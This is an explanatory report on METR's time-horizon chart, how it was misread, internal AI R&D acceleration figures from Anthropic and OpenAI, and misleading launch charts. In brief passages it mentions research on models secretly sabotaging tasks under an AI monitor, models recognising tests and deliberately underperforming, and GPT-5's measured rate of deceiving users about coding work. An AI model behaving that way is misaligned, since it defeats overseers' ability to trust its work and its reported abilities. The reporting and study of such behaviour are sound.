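Other researchers have reached a similar view of the logistic formula. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a website of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic formula with another. Both formulas ranked the models in much the same order. The paper describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that does not explain how a model's reasoning fails on harder problems.

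### Why a one-hour horizon did not automate one-hour jobs

In spring 2025 the best models had horizons of one to two hours, yet people still wrote their own emails. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) offered three explanations.

A model's time horizon depends on the kind of task. Ho cites a speculative conversion of chess ratings into time, which would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. METR also later found that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models process images poorly. METR lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee as about two minutes. The method hardly applies to some kinds of work. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance coding job, which ought to reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict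 whether a model would succeed.

Ho's next explanation is reliability. A one-hour horizon at 50% success became about 15 minutes at 80%, and on the logistic curve it would fall below a minute at 99%. He considers the objection that people fail too, since METR's testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks, but answers that many of them lacked the right expertise or got bored. The objection has some force, because few offices get 99% success from their staff on hour-long tasks. Failures matter more when they are hard to detect, because a worker who has to check everything may save little time. METR adds in its list that even if a better model needs half as many interventions, its failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

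Ho's most fully illustrated explanation is context. A model can write a plausible email in seconds, but answering a real one may require knowing what the sender said over lunch, how the recipient feels about the project, and which offers are worth accepting. The chart's tasks deliberately leave out such knowledge so that people and AI start with the same information. METR agrees, and says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work.

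Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, replied under a copy of Ho's essay that he broadly agreed about the differences between kinds of task. He predicted that tasks closer to economic output would be harder for AI by a constant factor, but that AI would improve at them at a similar rate. The disagreement over what the chart implies for jobs centers on this prediction. If he is right, a hundredfold gap would take about seven doublings to close, or four years at the original seven-month rate. If the rates differ, the gap may never close.

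### The November 2026 update

Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that it looked difficult to extend the suite beyond its longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. METR released an extended version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work.

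The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the technology publication The Information for the claims that task lengths double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person roughly a working week. The article also says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four was a later estimate for recent models.

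A working month is about two doublings from a 40-hour horizon. At the reported rate, models would reach it in the first half of 2027, a year or more before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues projected. This forecast depends on the longest tasks in the suite, for which human timings are hardest to get. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that there might be another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than any yet tested. On a flat stretch, the horizon would rise quickly without much gain in ability.

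Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said the models' shortfall didn't surprise him.

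A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning requires each attempt to be judged quickly, which is hard to do for a research plan. METR's use of marking programs also favours work that is easy to check, so its main chart may show the abilities that are improving fastest. Kwa predicts that messier work improves at a similar rate from a lower starting point. Testing this requires results from several generations of models, and the rate can't be measured when no model produces a useful design.

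## How the task-length chart spread, and what readers took from it

METR's paper covered software and research tasks, but soon after the chart came out in March 2025, people sharing it began to leave out that limit. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that the researchers claimed nothing about tasks in general, but that people who posted the chart on social media did. None of the posts they had seen acknowledged that a trend in software might not hold for other kinds of thinking. Marcus has long criticized the AI industry's claims, so he had a motive to look for overstatement. Still, people kept misreading the chart in the same way over the next year and a half.

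### From a research post to the newspapers

Forecasters took up the chart early. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. The group's forecasts extend the trend in task lengths and allow each doubling to take less time than the last. Small changes in that assumption have large effects. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months in total, so the projected time horizon becomes infinite within five years. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, it takes ten years.

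In a January note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors accepted that growth in task length should speed up eventually, since an AGI would presumably have an infinite horizon, but warned that there is little data on how quickly this would happen. Varying that one assumption moves the AI Futures Project's date for the first "automated coder" anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

By early 2026 investors and journalists were also discussing the chart. In January two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in *2026* that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks, and they cited METR for its rate of growth. On 5 February an MIT Technology Review article called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Later that month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at more than 14 hours. Lee thinks this result did a lot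 to create the impression that progress was accelerating.

*AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, 2026), a Sky News report on the local radio station's website, explained the chart to a general audience days after that result. In March, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026) that when a measure becomes a meme, "it gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision."

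The most prominent report came in April from Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who visited METR's office. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reprints his article. Roose wrote that no other data about AI had "captured the public's attention quite like" METR's chart. He gave no survey or audience figure, and in the next paragraph he said the people obsessed with the chart were AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers.

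Other accounts also suggest that the chart's audience was narrower than "the public". Lee says that anyone who has followed AI over the past year has probably seen the chart. Thompson says it dominates discussion among people who believe AI is the most important technology of their lifetime, and then explains it for "the uninitiated". The Sky News report begins by describing a graph that the tech world watches, which suggests the reporter didn't expect listeners to know it. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told Roose that the chart had reached audiences beyond Silicon Valley's AI community. The coverage supports him, but it doesn't show how many of the people who came across the chart in the news remembered or understood it.

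By autumn the chart's fame was already fading a little. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, a post in Ethan Mollick's newsletter on using AI, One Useful Thing, said it "used to be the most famous chart in AI" and that "the benchmark ran out". METR released its extended version a few weeks later.

### Four misreadings

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but many readers take it to be the number of hours an AI can work without help. Claude Opus 4.6's result was 14.5 hours, which means it fails about half of the tasks of that length. The newsletter Natural 20 described this as nearly two working days of expert labour "replaced in a single AI session". Roose's article contains a milder version of the same misreading, introducing the chart as an answer to the question of how long agents can work before they get stuck. Natural 20 also reported that MIT Technology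 Review had called the chart "misleading", but the magazine's headline used the word "misunderstood", and METR had recommended the article as particularly nuanced.

People also apply the chart to every kind of work, a mistake Marcus and Davis noticed in 2025. The first myth on Thompson's list is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. More careful writers can make a milder version of this mistake. Much like Anson Ho, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, attributes the slow automation of office work to the context, planning and coordination that real jobs require. Even getting a shelf put up means choosing a place and a design, hiring a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the result, and Todd thinks current AI is very bad at all of these. He then writes that the chart suggests this is about to change. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions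 and involve no other people, so progress on them is evidence about coordination only if abilities improve together. METR's Thomas Kwa expects that they do but has not shown it.

The 50% success rate is the detail most easily lost. Roose writes that the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" was doubling every seven months, and his article in The Star never mentions the 50% threshold. The Sky News reporter did explain that the models fail as often as they succeed, and that a business run that way wouldn't last long. Yet the same report in Coast FM says AI is getting "twice as good" every seven months, which treats task length as a measure of quality. The January note for METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

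Sequoia also told founders that agents should be able to work "reliably" on tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. It didn't explain how it got these dates, but it estimated that agents in January 2026 could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives roughly the same dates.

| Length of task | Sequoia's date | Date from a 30-minute start | Compared with METR's longest tasks (about 30 hours) |
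|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 2028 | May 2028 | about a quarter as long |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 2034 | January 2033 | 67 times as long |
| Working century (200,000 hours) | 2037 | November 2036 | 6,700 times as long |

Thirty minutes is close to GPT-5's 80% horizon, while the best models' 50% horizons were already several hours. So Sequoia seems to have used the 80% version of the chart, and "reliably" in its forecast probably means an 80% success rate.

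The table also shows how the trend can be extrapolated without limit. Going from half-hour tasks to century-long ones takes 18.6 doublings, more than the chart had recorded since GPT-2. With a doubling time of four months, which several later estimates support, the trend would reach century-long tasks in early 2032 instead of late 2036. Nobody has measured an AI system, or timed a person, on a task nearly that long.

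It isn't even clear what a three-year horizon would mean. According to the January note for METR, it could mean that an AI can replace someone on a three-year project while a manager gives the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks in which the AI works back and forth with a person, so the author concludes that there is no right answer.

### Marcus and the growing baby

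In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, and alarmed posts spread on Twitter. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that people were falling for what he calls the trillion pound baby fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling at that pace. If a 3.5 kg newborn did, it would weigh a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday. Marcus made the same objection to a forecast that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030. He also quoted a joke that time horizons would one day be 580 times the age of the universe.

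The baby comparison shows that the doubling must stop, but not when. Parents know roughly how big adults get, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI. Marcus listed things that might end the growth, including shortages of energy and chips, developers training their models specifically for software tests, and methods that work only where a computer can check the answer, but he gave no dates. Six months later, according to press reports, the best models could complete tasks that take a person a working week, so the growth hadn't stopped yet.

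His objections to what the chart measures have held up better. He criticized the 50% threshold and the narrow range of tasks, and argued that many recent gains came from code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses around the models, which he thought would help most in coding and mathematics. He also cited Ramez Naam's comparison showing that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure. A reader who saw only METR's chart might have concluded that AI in general had leapt ahead.

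Marcus was less fair to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who had worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart. Marcus called this a red herring because the chart still had plenty of room at 80% success. At METR's usual ratio, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about three or four hours at 80%, and the suite has suitable tasks of that length. But Wildeford was right about the widely shared 50% line, because METR itself said it could no longer measure reliably above 16 hours.

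### A warning and an investment case

The people who extend the line furthest often disagree about whether to welcome the outcome. Roose compares the chart to a Rorschach test, in which people see whatever is already on their minds. According to the Star, he describes optimists who cite it as proof that AGI is close, worriers who cite it as proof of coming catastrophe, and chief executives who change strategy because AI might replace whole departments.

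Sources that use the chart draw different conclusions from it. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a programme from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, uses "that METR graph" as the second of seven exhibits and later calls for limits on dangerous research. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recommends the chart to policymakers and describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. Sequoia's essay doesn't discuss danger. It acknowledges that agents "hallucinate, lose context" and sometimes go confidently wrong, but treats these as product faults that developers are learning to fix.

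Some people in AI safety now think the chart does their cause more harm than good. They argue that investors and companies can act at once on a precise rate of growth, while ordinary people can do little with it. They add that the most widely read coverage of it stresses safety no more than other writing about AI does. They also fear that the chart will become a target. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but manufacturers came to treat it as a schedule to meet.

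The complaint about coverage is too harsh on the newspapers and fits Sequoia's essay much better. Two of the three sections with headings in Roose's article are about danger. He explains the fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems in a rapidly accelerating cycle. He asked METR's researchers for the odds that one would begin in 2026, and their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%. He ends with METR's research on whether models can secretly sabotage a task while a second AI watches them, and with evidence that some models recognise tests and can deliberately do badly on them. The Sky News report compares the mood in tech to the early days of COVID.

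There is also little evidence that the chart by itself brings money into AI. Roose writes that it is perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" to say the chart is holding up the global stock market, but he gives no figures that separate its effect from everything else investors see. Sequoia's authors had already decided that AGI had arrived, mainly because of coding agents. Their essay has one paragraph on METR's trend, which probably gave them a number for that belief.

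The worry about targets is better supported. According to Roose, OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. That contest makes little statistical sense. The January note for METR says it hardly matters whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and its author says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half.

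Sceptics have also shared METR's findings. In 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial in which software developers worked with and without AI coding tools. The developers estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. Sceptics took this as proof that the AI coding boom was hype, just as optimists had seized on the chart. A follow-up in early 2026 estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster, which weakens the sceptics' argument from the first result but is not much evidence about the chart.

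METR is fairly independent compared with the companies whose models it tests. Roose reports that it has about 30 staff, relies mainly on private philanthropy and takes no money from the large AI companies, though it accepts free computing credits. Many readers know that its founders came from another AI safety non-profit, and some may therefore discount its charts as advocacy. But METR also published the trial that counted against its own best-known result.

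### What METR's staff say about it

METR's researchers have repeatedly asked people to read less into the chart. Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that "there are a bunch of ways" in which people read too much into it, as Thompson reports. The January note says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Witkin partly blames the research itself, and reasonably warns that the chart's "memetic energy" is a sign that experts will accept flawed work when it lends rigour to a story they already believe.

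The January note still defends the long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, and treats it as more important than any single model's figure. But it also reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. That works out at a doubling every three and a half months, so the long-run rate was already too slow to describe the recent past.

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Roose that the team hadn't expected such a straight line and that she wasn't sure how long it would continue. Joel Becker, a researcher there, told Sky News that METR was "increasingly nervous" about its measurements, given the enormous range of possible values for Claude Opus 4.6. He also said that progress appeared to be accelerating and that he had stopped paying into a pension. After the Opus 4.6 result, another METR researcher posted a note to old college friends predicting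 more chaos than anyone alive had experienced.

These statements are consistent, since someone can be unsure of a measurement and still be alarmed by the trend. But they make it harder to blame the public's overreaction entirely on careless readers. A journalist who talks to METR's staff hears careful warnings about confidence intervals, but will more easily remember that one of the people who make the chart no longer sees the point of saving for retirement.

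METR's newer measurements will probably be harder to turn into a popular chart. METR uses verbal ratings for its task of designing AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

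## Charts from inside the AI companies

While METR was running out of tasks for its public chart, the AI companies had begun to measure their own research. Their figures cover models and work that outsiders can't access, and the companies decide how much to publish. Forecasters want these figures because recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop that some fear could cause an intelligence explosion, should show up inside the companies first.

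### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they got most of what they asked for, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

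The curve behind this estimate plots AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI combines Anthropic's own tests with public ones, according to hugobowne's online notes, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new pace, one year adds as many points as about 23 months did before (18 to 34 months across the interval). The ratio compares rates of improvement, so it doesn't mean the models are 1.9 times as capable.

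METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, though it called that figure uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's models would be improving at roughly 1.2 times their old pace without AI, instead of about 1.9 times. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Their finding conflicts with METR's less than it appears to, because spending pays for staff and experiments as well as training compute, and METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

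Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls, where users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's. Developers in an earlier METR trial misjudged how much AI had helped them, which is another reason for caution.

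Even if a twelvefold gain is accurate, the company could be moving only about twice as fast. If AI makes half of the work in a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged half then takes up over 90% of the time.

### Several lines through the same scores

The trend an index shows depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a one-off jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading. Three of them finished training between July and October, and adding new internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card to METR's 1.9.

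To see why a few extra points matter so much, suppose a company's best score had been rising by 10 points a year and stood at 150 in October 2025.

| Months later | Model | Score | Prediction: one jump of 5 points, then the old pace | Prediction: no jump, 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Released | 160 | 160 | 159.5 |
| 9 | Released | 163.5 | 162.5 | 164.3 |
| 12 | Unreleased | 169 | 165 | 169 |

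Both lines pass within about a point of the two released models but give very different forecasts, and only the unreleased model's score distinguishes them. Real scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's public table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval covers about half a year of progress at Epoch's recent rate of 14 points a year, which is a lot for a trend that is only a year old.

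The comparison period matters as much as the recent scores. METR listed reasons to think that Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, which would make any later growth look faster. Naam argues that much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That is almost the same multiple as METR's, but it describes the whole industry and an acceleration that began a year and a half earlier.

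Todd encountered this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. Outside analysts thought the model was on trend for the Epoch index, while Anthropic's version seemed to show six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both conclusions came from the same Anthropic scores.

Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways to guard against such effects. One method counts only models that set a record, another counts only the main numbered releases, and the other two spread the best score over every day so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Its main conclusions about acceleration held up under all four. Anyone can also refit a line to the points in Anthropic's chart, but outsiders can't rerun the tests, because some are private and the newest models are unreleased.

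### Evidence that METR could not publish

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions, to disclose that redactions had happened, and to say which findings depended on them. In the report's opening, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived, and Anthropic redacted that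 analysis.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was describing. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but it also suits Anthropic, which has trade secrets and was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

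The ozone researchers could catch mistakes much more easily, because they could check Britain's ground readings against an American satellite. Nobody has a second, independent set of measurements for Anthropic's unreleased models. METR can check the company's figures, but readers can check only the parts of METR's reasoning that Anthropic has not removed.

METR's record of criticizing Anthropic's risk reports gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey was small and badly framed. In a second report, published alongside the November one, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown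 calls*.

METR still depends on Anthropic for access. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, that the co-author declined, and that METR's updated rules would require someone in that position to step aside. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

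A separate arrangement between Anthropic and METR may produce better evidence. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and broadly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

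### How much of the research AI does

Some company charts track the share of research work that AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says Claude has not reached AL5 in any area. It also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

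Todd extended Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone fit very different forecasts. A straight line through them passes 50% in early 2027 and reaches 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve passes 50% in October 2026. Constant exponential growth would exceed 100% in November 2026, so growth would have to slow before then. People would still oversee the work even if the share at AL4 reached 100%.

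OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an 18 November update to a September report, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Success rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

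OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and code for running models, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring went from 10% of the tasks to 40%, overall success would climb from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the work can also hide improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes researchers assigning agents more complex and longer-running work, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

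OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. Staff said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep the agents for three months. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These answers measure how much people value their own company's tool, and are weak evidence of how fast the models are improving.

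People still supply most of the ideas. When researchers named the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

OpenAI found only a small acceleration on a measure similar to METR's. The Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, compared with 90% faster at Anthropic. Anthropic's figure is relative to the company's own slower past, while OpenAI's is relative to the recent industry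 frontier, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both could be right if Anthropic was partly catching up.

### Sixteen minutes at work, nine hours on the chart

Naam uses the companies' data to argue that the task-length chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and requests that were ambiguous or impossible.

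He calculates the lengths the chart would predict using a rule of thumb that connects it to the Epoch index. Among the models METR tested, each extra five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's index score gives an estimate of its horizon even if METR never tested it. The predictions are 33 times the length he found at OpenAI and 41 times the length he found at Google, which works out to roughly nine hours and six hours. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots the real figures more than a hundredfold, though its forecasts have since been revised.

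A large gap was likely because METR times newcomers to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce his ratios to about 3 and 4. He also concedes that exponential growth closes gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. This assumes that AI performance improves as fast on real work as on the tests, which METR's Thomas Kwa predicts.

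Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Judging by OpenAI's published success rates, the answer seems to depend on which rate is used. The table applies METR's formula to these rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

| OpenAI's agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
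| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length doubled about every five months at 50% success, close to the pace on METR's chart, but barely changed at 80%. The 80% values are uncertain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation, so small changes in the success rates would shift them a lot. Naam had monthly data over a wider range of lengths, and his finding of slow growth at 80% may well hold up. If so, the agents were succeeding more often on long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The 50% line may matter more for the fear of runaway AI research, since a researcher who runs many agents at once can discard the failures if they are easy to spot, while the 80% line is closer to what managers in most offices need.

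Naam's criticism of METR's chart as a picture of present-day work is therefore strong, but his claim about its rate of growth is less secure. He makes very little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not released comparable figures, which he calls irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

### Who took notice

METR's November report came out while the US midterm elections dominated the news, as Mother Jones points out. News outlets in several countries covered it anyway, and both CNA and Infobae put the ratio, about twice as fast, in their headlines. Patrick Wood, an editor who wrote the preface to the German reprint, counted 153 uses of the word "acceleration". He took the report as support for his own "multiplier" of AI capability and shortened the multiplier's doubling time from 3.1 months to 3.0.

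The strongest reaction came from AI safety specialists, several of whose statements were collected by Mother Jones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said he was "scared, sad, and angry" and now expected an intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Paul Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine calls the six-month fear an outlier even in this group, most of whom put the extreme risks a few years away. It also notes that the group is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other.

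They were alarmed partly because the result far exceeded their forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz had already expected something like METR's result and changed his mind only slightly. People who learned of the result from a headline had no forecast to compare it with.

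Others were unconvinced because so much of the evidence was hidden. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". OpenAI's report two weeks later strengthened the sceptics' case, because it had richer data and showed a smaller acceleration. Cotra agreed with the sceptics on one point, that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

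## Misleading charts at product launches

Companies publish launch charts on the day they release a model, usually as bars or a table comparing it with its predecessor and rivals. The charts are advertising as well as evidence, and since early 2025 critics have found errors or lopsided comparisons in several of them. Outsiders can't rerun tests on a company's unreleased models, but anyone can check whether a launch chart matches the numbers printed on it.

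### Bars that didn't match their numbers

OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 in August 2025 included a slide of scores on SWE-bench, a software-repair test. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 69.1% and the older GPT-4o scored 30.8%. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* points out, so GPT-5 seemed far ahead of both. If that height was right for GPT-4o, GPT-5's bar was 2.4 times as tall as o3's, when it should have been 8% taller. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) notes that a bar for 52.8% on the same slide was taller than the one for 69.1%.

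Another slide compared how often the models deceived people about coding work. It labeled GPT-5's rate as 50% and o3's as 47.4%, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. This time the error was in GPT-5's number, which OpenAI's revised blog post put at 16.5%, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI's GPT-5 launch hit by chart controversy*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "mega chart screwup". He explained on Reddit that the company had botched the bars overnight and got the numbers wrong on a different slide, and OpenAI's official account apologised for an "unintentional chart crime". Carelessness is the likelier explanation, because the deception rate on screen was three times worse than the corrected one. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* wrongly says that slide made GPT-5 look better than it was. The SWE-bench slide did make GPT-5 look better,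 but only compared with OpenAI's own older models.

Viewers caught these mistakes because the bars didn't match their labels. On a chart with a cut axis (one that starts above zero), every bar matches its label. Suppose model A scores 80%, model B scores 84%, and the chart is 100 mm tall.

| Vertical axis | Height of A | Height of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 80 mm | 84 mm | 1.05 times as tall |
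| 78% to 86% | 25 mm | 75 mm | 3 times as tall |

Knowing about truncated axes doesn't protect people much. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports five studies in which people judged the differences shown in bar graphs. Starting the vertical axis above zero made the differences seem larger to 83.5% of participants, and the effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it. Even PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible.

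Cutting an axis can be reasonable. A rise in accuracy from 97% to 99% looks trivial on a full scale, but it means the model makes a third as many mistakes. A line chart or a chart of error rates would show this without the misleading bar heights that a cut axis produces.

### Sixty-four tries against one

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 and marketed it as the world's smartest AI. Its evidence included a graph of scores on AIME 2025, a set of questions from an American mathematics competition, on which two versions of Grok 3 beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high. An OpenAI employee accused xAI of publishing misleading results.

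The Grok scores, 93.3% and 90.8%, came from "consensus at 64", as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* explains. The model tries each question 64 times, and its most common answer is graded. On first attempts, the two versions scored 77.3% and 82%, below the 86.6% that xAI's critics cited for o3-mini-high. xAI's graph left out o3-mini-high's score with 64 tries.

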